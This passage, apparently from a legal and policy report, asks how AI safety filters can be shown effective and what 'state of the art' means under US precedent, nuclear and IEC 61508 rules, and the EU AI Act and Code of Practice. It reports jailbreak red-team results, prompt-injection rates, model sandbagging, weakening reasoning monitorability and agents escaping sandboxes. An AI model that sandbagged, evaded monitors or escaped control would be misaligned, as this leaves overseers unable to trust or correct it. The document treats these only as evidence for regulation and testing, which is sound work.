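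In American Petroleum Institute v. EPA (2013), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule requiring refiners to buy millions of gallons of fuel made from grass and wood waste, although producers had delivered essentially none in the two previous years. The court struck down the 2012 figure because the EPA had deliberately favoured a high forecast to encourage production. The judges also noted that the rule put pressure on the wrong companies, since refiners could not make the fuel themselves. AI developers are closer to the PVC makers than to the refiners, because they build their own filters and can improve them.

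### Best available techniques in the European Union

European regulators use similar words but take a more cautious approach. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 requires permits for large plants to reflect the "best available techniques". It defines these as the most effective and advanced industrial methods whose development indicates that they are practically suitable as a basis for emission limits. The German Immission Control Act uses a similar test. "Best" means most effective in protecting the environment as a whole, and "available" means developed on a scale that lets the industry use the technique under economically and technically viable conditions. A plant in Poland may have to use a technique that exists only in Japan if the operator can reasonably get access to it.

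A newer method usually counts as an "emerging technique", which the directive defines as a novel technique that, if developed commercially, could protect the environment better, or equally well at lower cost. Member states must encourage such techniques, and authorities can temporarily relax a plant's limits while it tests one. The original directive allowed nine months for a test, and a 2024 amendment extended this to 30 months.

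By these definitions, Safeguard B would probably be an emerging technique until another company had shown that it could run B at full scale. A regulator could let a developer try B in place of A for a few months with a limited group of users, and require it to return to A, or to something equally good, if B did not work well enough. The trial would produce evidence about B without making every company depend on it. But the EU process is even slower than TeleTrusT's two-year cycle for its guide. EU officials settle the best available techniques for each industry through long negotiations with companies, governments and environmental groups, and plants then normally have four years to comply.

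### How precise an order must be

A company also needs to know what a rule requires it to do. An employee at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, installed a file-sharing program on a work computer and exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

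In LabMD v. FTC (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD to have a reasonable data security programme. The court assumed for the sake of argument that the company's poor security had been unlawful, but held that the order was too vague to enforce. It imagined a later hearing about whether LabMD had obeyed, at which the FTC's expert would say that a reasonable programme must include a certain measure and LabMD's expert would disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge decide between them. The judge would end up designing the programme one measure at a time, and the company could be penalised for having guessed wrongly.

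The ruling concerned an order against one company, so legislators can still impose a general duty to use reasonable or state-of-the-art safeguards. But the ruling makes such a duty harder to enforce through orders. Under the court's reasoning, an order to "maintain reasonable safeguards against misuse" would probably be too vague. An order to run an output filter on every request about pathogens, and to retest it within 14 days of learning of a successful attack, would be much more likely to hold up. After LabMD, the FTC wrote more specific data-security orders, which listed particular measures and required outside assessments.

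A precise order can become outdated in a field that changes quickly. An order that named Safeguard A could oblige a developer to keep using it after attackers had learned to defeat it. Orders that specify a test result or a procedure stay useful longer than those that specify a product.

### Lead time, forecasts and revision in AI regulation

Courts that upheld rules requiring unproven technology usually had reason to think that companies had enough time, the agency had a reasoned forecast, and someone could correct the rule if the forecast proved wrong. All three issues came up in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the source of Leventhal's remarks about projection. Congress had ordered steep cuts in exhaust pollution from 1975 cars but let the EPA postpone them for a year. The EPA refused because it predicted that catalytic converters would be ready.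 The court sent the refusal back because the EPA had not shown that its prediction method was reliable, and an error could have stopped manufacturers from selling cars. The EPA then granted the extra year with milder interim limits, and most new American cars had converters in 1975.

An AI regulator could fairly easily give developers enough lead time. A tested filter is quick to install, so developers may need only months to comply, while power companies need years. A short lead time also suits a field in which nobody can say much about the models of 2030. But under Portland Cement, a shorter lead time gives the regulator less room to rely on prediction. For a rule that takes effect in six months, the regulator would need evidence that the safeguard nearly works already.

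The forecast is the hardest condition to meet. A regulator that predicts how a filter will perform next year must also predict attackers' methods. The EPA had an easier task with scrubbers because it could measure sulphur dioxide in pounds and did not have to predict an adversary's response. The AI regulator would also depend heavily on developers' confidential data, and it would have to publish enough about its tests for critics to check them. Full publication would show attackers what the filter can recognise and let developers tune their filters to the test. The regulator could instead publish its method and results but show the newest attacks only to the companies concerned, under a duty of secrecy. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that as sufficient disclosure.

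Companies can make revisions easily, but American agencies are slow to do so. The EPA took about 15 months to go from its proposal (EPA 2025) to the partial repeal, and AI developers release several models in that time. A regulator could set a maximum failure rate in the rule and update the test attacks more often through a simpler procedure. It would need clear legal authority to do this, because harder attacks make the same failure rate stricter, and the carmakers' successful challenge to the test dummies suggests that companies must know in advance how the regulator will test them.

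A fallback like OSHA's respirators would reduce the damage from a bad forecast. Suppose a regulator gives developers nine months to halve the share of attacks that get past their filters. If a company cannot meet the deadline, the rule could let it keep its model on the market but require it to restrict the riskiest functions to verified customers. The company would lose some business but would not have to close, and the public would not have to rely on a filter that had missed its target.

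## What can prove a safeguard with a short record

A regulator that sets a maximum failure rate for filters still has to decide what evidence shows that a filter meets it. A court has the same problem when it asks whether Safeguard B was ready for use. The most familiar evidence is a record of use, but B has existed for only three months. Engineers have often had to approve equipment with no operating history, and have relied on three other kinds of proof.

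In a controlled test, somebody exposes the safeguard to chosen conditions and counts its failures, for example by sending a filter 3,000 harmful requests and recording how many get through. Analysis works from the design and undisputed principles. For example, nobody needs a trial to establish that a computer with no network connection cannot send a stolen file over the internet. Independent replication means that somebody with no stake in the result repeats a test or an analysis and reaches a similar answer. In the dispute over cement dust, an engineer for a manufacturer recalculated one of the EPA's results and got a figure twice as high, and a neutral laboratory could have found out which was right.

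TeleTrusT's guide requires assessors to score a measure for practical proof, so they have to decide how much weight to give each kind of proof. Nuclear regulators and the engineers who write industrial safety standards have faced the same question for longer.

### Reactors with new safety features

The American rule for novel reactors, 10 CFR 50.43(e), applies to designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997. It also applies to designs that use passive or other innovative means of keeping the plant safe, such as a tank that cools the reactor by gravity when the pumps fail. The applicant can demonstrate the performance of each safety feature by "analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof".

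The applicant must also show, by the same kinds of proof, that the features affect one another only in acceptable ways. It needs enough data to check its analytical tools, mostly computer simulations, across normal operation, sudden changes and specified accidents. Alternatively, it can test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. Elsewhere, the Code of Federal Regulations defines a prototype as similar to the planned design in size and all features. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require extra safety features or a particular site to protect the public during the tests.

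Westinghouse relied on analysis and tests under an earlier version of this rule. Its AP600 reactor used gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, and no utility had operated one. Engineers tested the cooling system on scaled-down models, including a quarter-height one at Oregon State University, and used the results to check the simulations. The NRC certified the design in 1999. A safety feature can therefore win approval without an operating record, but a simulation not checked against data is not enough.

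AI developers can verify part of a safeguard by analysis. An engineer can read the code and confirm that every answer passes through the output filter before a user sees it. But nobody can calculate from known principles which answers the filter will catch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), mathematical proofs of safety do not yet scale to large models, and they assume that the conditions of use match those of the test. Evidence that a filter catches what it should has to come from tests or use.

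The nuclear rule on how features affect one another is also relevant, because developers usually run several safeguards in layers. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of attacks and their misses are unrelated, an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If the same attacks defeat both filters, the second adds nothing. A developer can find out which is the case only by testing the filters together, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a separate step from testing each control alone.

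In March 2026 the NRC published an optional new set of licensing rules, Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2026). Its section on *Design requirements* accepts much the same kinds of proof, but the applicant must also consider the conditions under which each feature has to work throughout the plant's lifetime, and assess how ageing, fatigue and radiation could weaken the plant's components. An AI filter does not wear out in this way, but it can become less effective as attackers learn how to get past it. A comparable AI rule could require a developer to state how long it expects its test results to remain valid, and why.

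### The "proven in use" route

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when it overheats. It normally requires manufacturers to follow prescribed development methods. A company that wants to use a component developed differently can instead try to show that the component is "proven in use". *Proven in use*, a definition from the certification company exida, lists the necessary evidence as sufficient operating hours, a revision history, a fault reporting system, and failure data from the field.

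The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) calls these requirements "very demanding". The company has to distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones, keep records of each revision of the device's built-in software, and show that the new application is "clearly comparable" to the old one. Under IEC guidance that Omron reproduces in *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software*, assessors also consider how novel the design is and what would happen if it failed. The standard has a separate route for existing software with no historical data that emphasizes analysis and testing. The second edition is still current, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third.

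Safeguard A would be hard to qualify as proven in use, even though most large developers have used it for two years. Developers would need a record of the dangerous answers it let through, separate records for each version of the filter, and a good reason to treat a new and more capable model as a comparable application. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so an outsider could rarely check this evidence.

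Even a very long record may not prove that a safeguard works. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls studying a claim based on such a record for the NRC between 2008 and 2010. An American company and its partner wanted to use their software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. How much that record proves depends on what the software was doing during those years and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

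### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a filter fails on each harmful request independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A tester who sees 300 clean trials can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

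After n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Three thousand clean trials thus support a failure rate below about 0.1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. One failure in 300 trials raises the 95 per cent bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

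*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies these figures to IEC 61508. For a safety function that acts only on demand, the paper's strictest case is a failure probability below one in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000 demands without a failure. For software that runs continuously, the strictest case is a failure probability below one in 100 million per hour, which takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

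They warn, however, that "plugging in the numbers" generally does not work. The trials must be independent, with a constant chance of failure, and the company must detect every failure. Future inputs must also have the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not good enough. In some software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that disables the safety function. A company could record millions of hours without failure in a setting where that combination never occurred, then install the software somewhere it occurs now and then. The record, though accurate, would be a poor guide to how often the software will fail there.

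### Attackers, rare harms and undetected failures

A jailbreak resembles that combination of inputs, except that people search for it. A filter might block all 3,000 requests in a test and then fail nearly every time once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most harmful requests. Whoever finds it can share it, so one discovery may lead to thousands of failures.

Requests in a test are often not independent either. Suppose a tester applies ten known techniques to 30 questions each. If a filter that blocks a technique once will block it every time, the 300 requests amount to ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent, but only for techniques like those ten. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would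 have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The number of real attempts at the worst harms is probably small, and nobody knows what it is. If 20 capable people tried to get help with a weapon in one year and a filter stopped all of them, that record would support a failure rate below about 14 per cent. If only two tried, a filter that fails half the time would still have one chance in four of stopping both. A company that reports no incidents usually cannot tell how many capable people tried, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

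The company also will not hear about every failure, because a user who obtains dangerous instructions has no reason to report it. If the company detects only one failure in ten, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates this difficulty. The Institute, a government body that tests AI models, searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability so that testers underestimate it. An automated monitor found no cases. If the trials were independent and detection were perfect, that would support a rate below about 0.11 per cent. But the Institute acknowledged that its monitors may miss some sandbagging, and in other experiments its detection methods were less accurate on a larger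 model with a more complex task. In a few transcripts, a model recognised the test and acted differently, so test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international group of experts writes for governments, stated that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies across time and applications. The 2026 edition, published in February, rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. It also identifies the limited evidence from real-world use as a key challenge for policymakers.

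The 2026 edition also reproduces figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. Across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over the period but remained relatively high. All the figures come from a single 2025 study by Zou and colleagues that Anthropic cited, so another group would need to repeat the tests before a court or regulator put much weight on a particular number.

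The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to defeat a safeguard, which suits adaptive attackers better than a failure rate on a fixed set of requests. Its December 2025 report draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The Institute looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

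That is a large increase in the effort an attack takes, but it comes from one comparison in one of the best-defended subjects. The safeguards also gave little protection once an attack had succeeded, since the jailbreak worked on 98 per cent of requests to the earlier model and 89 per cent to the later one. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It cautions that compliance with a request does not by itself measure danger, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

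Protection also varied by model and by type of misuse. In another comparison, experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, but only 10 minutes for a different kind of harmful request on that model. A model with published weights took 20 minutes. More capable models were not reliably better protected, since differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing them. A useful claim that an output filter is proven therefore needs evidence about that particular filter, on a particular model, against a particular kind of misuse.

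A second outside group found differences at least as large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against a selection of models. FAR.AI calculated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find an attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. The two groups used different methods, so their agreement that protection is very uneven is a kind of replication.

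Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter both requests and answers, is unusually well documented for a developer's own trial. In a January 2025 paper, the company reported that 183 outsiders spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to defeat a prototype. None found a single approach that produced full answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, 86 per cent succeeded without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24 per cent.

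Anthropic then let the public attack the lighter version for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, says the filters successfully defended against universal jailbreaks across thousands of hours of testing. That is accurate for the prototype, but the lighter version was closer to what a company could use in practice.

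If each person in the first trial counts as one independent attempt, 183 failures put a tester's chance of success below about 1.6 per cent. The later result of four out of 339, or about 1.2 per cent, is consistent with that bound, even though the filters and questions had changed. But a success rate per attacker understates the danger, because one person who succeeds can publish the method. The UK AI Security Institute provides some independent support for Anthropic's results. It names these classifiers among the measures that preceded the improvement against biological misuse, but it did not measure their effect separately.

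A trial of this kind would make Safeguard B much easier to defend in court. The inventor would have to publish the design and all the results, including the failures, and outsiders would have to test the version that other companies would install.

### How a record expires

Changing the model can weaken a safeguard's record even if the safeguard stays the same. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning works only while the reasoning remains readable and reflects what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, so successful monitoring of earlier models is weaker evidence of Astra's safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already warned that some kinds of training can make written reasoning misleading. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a report on how such oversight could deteriorate.

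A filter's past record can also stop being good evidence that it works. The Institute points out that a more capable model may be easier to attack if a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret its exchanges with a user. New attacks can also make a filter less effective even when the model hasn't changed, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends tracking a safeguard's performance after release.

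Tests are much quicker to repeat than experience in use. A developer could run the same 3,000 attacks against a new model within days, but would need two more years to build another two-year record of use. If the filter blocked all the attacks again, the developer would have good evidence that they still fail. But the new model might make other attacks possible, so the developer would also need experts to look for them.

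In 2025 Anthropic's policy required the company to review and re-approve its safeguards at least once a year, according to a comparison of developers' policies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. An annual review is too slow by itself for a company that releases several models a year. Developers could instead record each test with its date and the versions of the safeguard and model tested, much as IEC 61508 requires for built-in software. A court could then see how much of the evidence concerned the model that caused the injury.

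### Measures with longer records

Some safeguards come from older fields and have much longer records. Banks, armed forces and software companies have protected valuable files for decades with encryption, hardware keys, access logs and rules that require two people to approve a sensitive operation. A model's weights are a computer file, and a control that protects one model's weights from theft will usually protect the next model's too. A proven-effective standard could therefore require strong weight security without waiting for evidence specific to AI or starting a new record for each model.

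The comparison has limits because the weights of a leading model may attract a foreign intelligence service, while most companies' security records come from dealing with ordinary criminals and careless employees. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic dealt with this in its 2025 policy by defining which attackers its security measures were meant to stop and which were out of scope. Google DeepMind did not list specific measures for each security level in its framework because it expected them to "evolve substantially".

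Access control has a long record in banking, where companies check customers' identities before opening accounts. An AI developer can use similar checks before giving a biologist a model with fewer restrictions. But AI may weaken some of these checks. When the UK AI Security Institute assesses whether models could copy themselves across the internet, one of the skills it tests is passing a financial company's identity check. Banks designed such checks to stop human impostors, and decades of success at that would be weaker evidence if a model could supply a convincing false identity.

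Software engineers have used sandboxes to isolate programs for decades, but mostly programs that cannot plan an escape, so that record only partly applies to AI agents. An agent may be able to find a flaw in the sandbox, and in recent incidents agents have escaped their developers' control. Engineers can still prove a lot about isolation by analysis, such as by confirming that a machine has no network connection, but agents often need network access to do their work.

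Weight security and identity checks also do little to stop a verified customer from misusing the model. To prevent that, a developer depends mostly on refusal training, filters and monitoring, the safeguards whose past records are most likely to stop applying when the model changes.

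## European Union rules for frontier AI

A developer that offers its model in the European Union may have to justify its safeguards to a regulator before anyone is harmed. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier developers mostly deal with the rules for general-purpose models, though a company that builds a hiring tool on one of those models has to follow the high-risk rules too. Both sets refer to the state of the art, but in different words.

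### Two formulas in the AI Act

The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Article 8*, providers must take into account the system's purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art on AI and AI-related technologies". Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows the same words in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Recent amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

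Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model.

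Article 55 applies the phrase "state of the art" only to the tests. The Act separately requires these providers to mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, but it does not require a filter to be state of the art. A developer that kept Safeguard A would therefore not break Article 55 merely because Safeguard B was more advanced, though it could do so by testing A only with old attacks.

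The words "generally acknowledged" in Article 8 are harder to interpret. The Kalkar decision required general recognition for the lowest level, the accepted rules of technology, but not for the state of the art. The German version of Article 8 combines the two levels in one phrase, *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*. A company could argue that this phrase makes accepted practice the standard, so it may wait to adopt a safeguard until most of its competitors have done so.

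That argument has some support. EU medical device law uses the same phrase, and *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) judged that in that field it means something close to current good industry practice. The paper also quotes a draft Commission request to European standards bodies, which says that the state of the art need not include research "still in an experimental stage". But this exclusion rules out only the highest Kalkar level, since a German court applying the middle level would also expect a successful trial. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 8 paraphrases the formula as "the latest developments in AI technology", which sounds much more demanding than common practice.

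A reasonable compromise is that experts must generally acknowledge that a method works, even if few companies use it yet. This distinction is workable, since TeleTrusT's guide scores recognition among experts separately from proof in practice. Safeguard B would not qualify today on any of these readings. It would qualify under the compromise if several laboratories confirmed its results and experts accepted them, even if most developers still used A.

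Article 55 leaves out "generally acknowledged", which suggests the tests for frontier models may have to be newer than the methods for high-risk systems. But the word "standardised" suggests older tests, because a test has to exist for a while before anybody can standardise it. The think tank interface warns that European standards bodies can take years to produce a detailed standard.

### Best practice and state of the art in the Code of Practice

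Independent experts drafted the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) in eleven months. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter's chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI supported it, while Meta refused to sign.

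The Code's glossary defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best at the time for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

Best practice in this sense resembles the German accepted rules but requires less proof, because a method can qualify through acceptance alone. The people who must accept it work for the companies that the EU rules cover, so even a weak filter would qualify if most of them agreed on it.

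The Code's definition of the state of the art is closer to the highest Kalkar level than to the middle one, because it starts with research. It also does not require a method to be available or to have worked in a trial. Read literally, it could include a technique that a university group demonstrated last month. The phrase therefore probably sets a higher standard in the Code than in Article 8.

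The Code requires the state of the art mainly for assessing risk. A company that signs must have a state-of-the-art safety framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks, and must keep it up to date. Its model evaluations, its analysis of how harm could come about and its estimates of the probability and severity of that harm must be at least state of the art. The same standard applies to its techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities, so that testers do not underestimate them, and for checking whether its safeguards work.

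The Code requires only "appropriate" safeguards, meaning ones that are suitable and necessary for their purpose. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach, and no measure in the chapter explicitly requires best practice. Safeguards must also be sufficiently robust against jailbreaks and further training that removes refusals. The Code's examples include filters, refusal training and staged access.

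One of the recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation, narrows this choice. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Few filters could meet that condition, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. But a recital does not by itself create a duty, and "often" leaves room for exceptions.

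Suppose the company in the earlier example signs the Code and keeps Safeguard A. It must test A with state-of-the-art methods, and consider how far attackers have already bypassed it and how likely it is to become less effective. If A proves effective and the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, the company may release the model. If A fails, the company cannot defend it by arguing that it is common practice. It must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. Whether the company needs B therefore depends largely on how effective A is.

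This division is sensible in a field where safeguards have short track records, because adopting a better test puts users at less risk than adopting a new filter. The weakness is that companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code at least makes companies set those levels in advance, which stops them from changing the levels just before a release.

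The rules on securing model weights are much more specific. The Code lists controls including multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security and a registry of every device that holds a copy of the weights. A company must also plan for outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. This definition avoids much of the vagueness that delayed the American airbag rule. The drafters could be precise about weight security because such controls have a much longer record than filters do.

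Sources disagree on how far the chapter goes beyond what companies already do. CSET says it goes far beyond current industry practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the measures in an earlier draft. Both could be right, because a company can promise a test in a policy document without carrying it out thoroughly.

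### What a company must show if it uses another method

A company may replace the controls listed for weight security with alternatives that achieve the same objectives. It must justify the substitution in its Model Report and give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must also describe every safety measure, explain why it is appropriate and state its limitations.

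The company must keep a record of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method, and the AI Office can ask to see that record. Under another recital, a new method deserves recognition as an advance in the state of the art if it is more efficient and demonstrably achieves equal or better safety. A developer that switched to Safeguard B would therefore need results from both filters on comparable attacks and would have to report what B missed.

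The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months and normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months. It must update the report sooner if, for example, a serious incident or a much better evaluation method undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET says signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", but under the Act that presumption comes from complying with formal European standards. Companies that do not sign must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance, so Meta's refusal to sign does not exempt it from the underlying duties.

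### A proposal for deciding what is state of the art

Neither the Act nor the Code explains who decides whether a method has reached the forefront. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) proposed an answer in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the think tank The Future Society. Marta Ziosi, a co-author, was a vice-chair in the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter.

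They argue that providers alone cannot determine the state of the art. If it goes beyond what providers accept, someone else has to validate it. They give this role to the wider community of experts, including academics, civil society groups and independent specialists. Anyone, including a provider, may advance the forefront if their claim survives a check such as peer review or independent reproduction.

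The memo sets three criteria, which its authors base on earlier EU law:

- **Availability:** providers must be technically able to adopt the measure. The Future Society (2026) adds in its summary that partial disclosure may be enough where full publication would create a security risk or make the method less effective.
- **Proportionality:** the measure must offer the best achievable combination of effectiveness and burden. Where risks are high or uncertain, the precautionary principle can justify a more demanding measure at greater cost.
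- **Verifiability:** people other than the provider must be able to check the claim, which requires clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

The process begins with monitoring for gaps in current methods, for instance after a new kind of attack appears. Companies, academics or other experts then develop measures to fill the gaps and share their evidence with the AI Office. The AI Office assesses whether a measure meets the criteria and announces any change. It can consult the Scientific Panel, independent experts whose panel the Act created to advise on general-purpose models.

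The paper also proposes that the AI Office keep a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. The EU already publishes similar documents on the best available techniques for factories, though these take years to negotiate.

### Safeguard B under the three criteria

Safeguard B probably meets the first criterion if other companies can build it from the published description or license it on fair terms. Proportionality depends on numbers that nobody has checked. Suppose A stops 95 per cent of test attacks and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless requests. If B stops 97 per cent, wrongly blocks 0.3 per cent and uses the same computing power, B is better. But if B wrongly blocks 2 per cent, it stops more attacks at the expense of more harmless requests, and neither filter is clearly the best combination. The precautionary principle would then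 favour B for questions about pathogens and perhaps A for questions about credit-card fraud.

B currently fails on verifiability because the only evidence comes from its inventor. Two capable laboratories could repeat the tests within a few months, and B could then enter the register without years of use, while A was still the industry's usual filter. The memo's standard is therefore well above common practice, but it still excludes unconfirmed claims, however impressive.

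Even registration would not automatically oblige other companies to install B, because the Code requires appropriate safeguards and its firmest state-of-the-art duties apply to assessment. But registration would make A harder to justify. An official could ask why a company had kept a filter that experts considered inferior, and the cost of switching would not be a sufficient reason.

### Burden, secrecy and the AI Office's capacity

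A register that changed often could take up much of a safety team's time. If the AI Office added four filters in a year and a company needed eight weeks to test each one with its own model, testing them one after another would take 32 weeks. Some of that work could be wasted if a filter became obsolete before the company finished testing it. The burden would be lighter if companies shared test results, which the Code encourages, and if the AI Office gave them a fixed period to respond to each change.

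Secrecy is a more serious problem. Partial disclosure protects a filter from attackers but makes it harder for rivals to copy and for critics to check. If only officials saw the evidence for B, a competitor could not look for errors in it. Giving qualified outsiders restricted access would help, provided they had no stake in the result.

A company that invents a safeguard might also submit it to raise its rivals' costs, or keep it secret. If the company had signed the Code, the AI Office would still learn about a secret method, since the Model Report has to cover all of the company's safety measures. But EU law protects commercial secrets, so officials could not simply pass the design on to competitors, even if they knew it was better than what those competitors used.

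The experts may also disagree. They have no procedure for counting votes, and peer reviewers often miss mistakes. The memo says that experts determine the state of the art, but the AI Office would have to decide contested cases. German courts gave the executive a similar role in disputes over nuclear safety, but a nuclear authority usually has a large technical staff and years to examine a plant.

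The AI Office is still building comparable expertise. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also developing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. According to an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the most demanding obligations still rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The Future Society helped to organise the letter and Uuk co-wrote the memo, so neither is a neutral source. Their concern is still reasonable, because a register of untested claims would be worse than no register.

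### When attackers get past a safeguard

The nearest precedent from the EU's highest court concerns data security. In July 2019 it emerged that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data of more than six million people appeared online. One of them, known as VB, claimed about €510 for her fear that somebody would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate. Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite (C-340/21) in December 2023.

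The claim concerned Article 32 of the GDPR, which applies the regulation's test of risk, cost and the state of the art to data security. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not to prevent every breach. National judges must identify the risks in each case and examine whether the measures, and the way the organisation applied them, suited those risks.

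But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, so VB did not have to show what was wrong with a security system she had never seen. The judges also held that a court may not treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient proof. An organisation cannot avoid paying compensation merely because criminals caused the damage. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event.

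If courts treated AI safeguards the same way, a jailbreak would not automatically show that Safeguard A had been inadequate. The developer would have to produce its test results, explain why A suited the risk and show that it had kept A working. A certificate, or a statement that most competitors used the same filter, would not be enough. This would help an injured person considerably, because a claimant in an American negligence case normally has to prove carelessness with evidence that the company mostly holds.

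The analogy has limits. The court relied on the GDPR's principle of accountability, and the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation like the one in the GDPR. They would have to sue under other rules, such as national negligence law or the new product liability directive. In a dispute over a fine, the Commission would normally have to prove the infringement, although the company's Model Report might supply much of the evidence. The court also did not define the state of the art or say how new a security measure has to be.

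### Enforcement since August 2026

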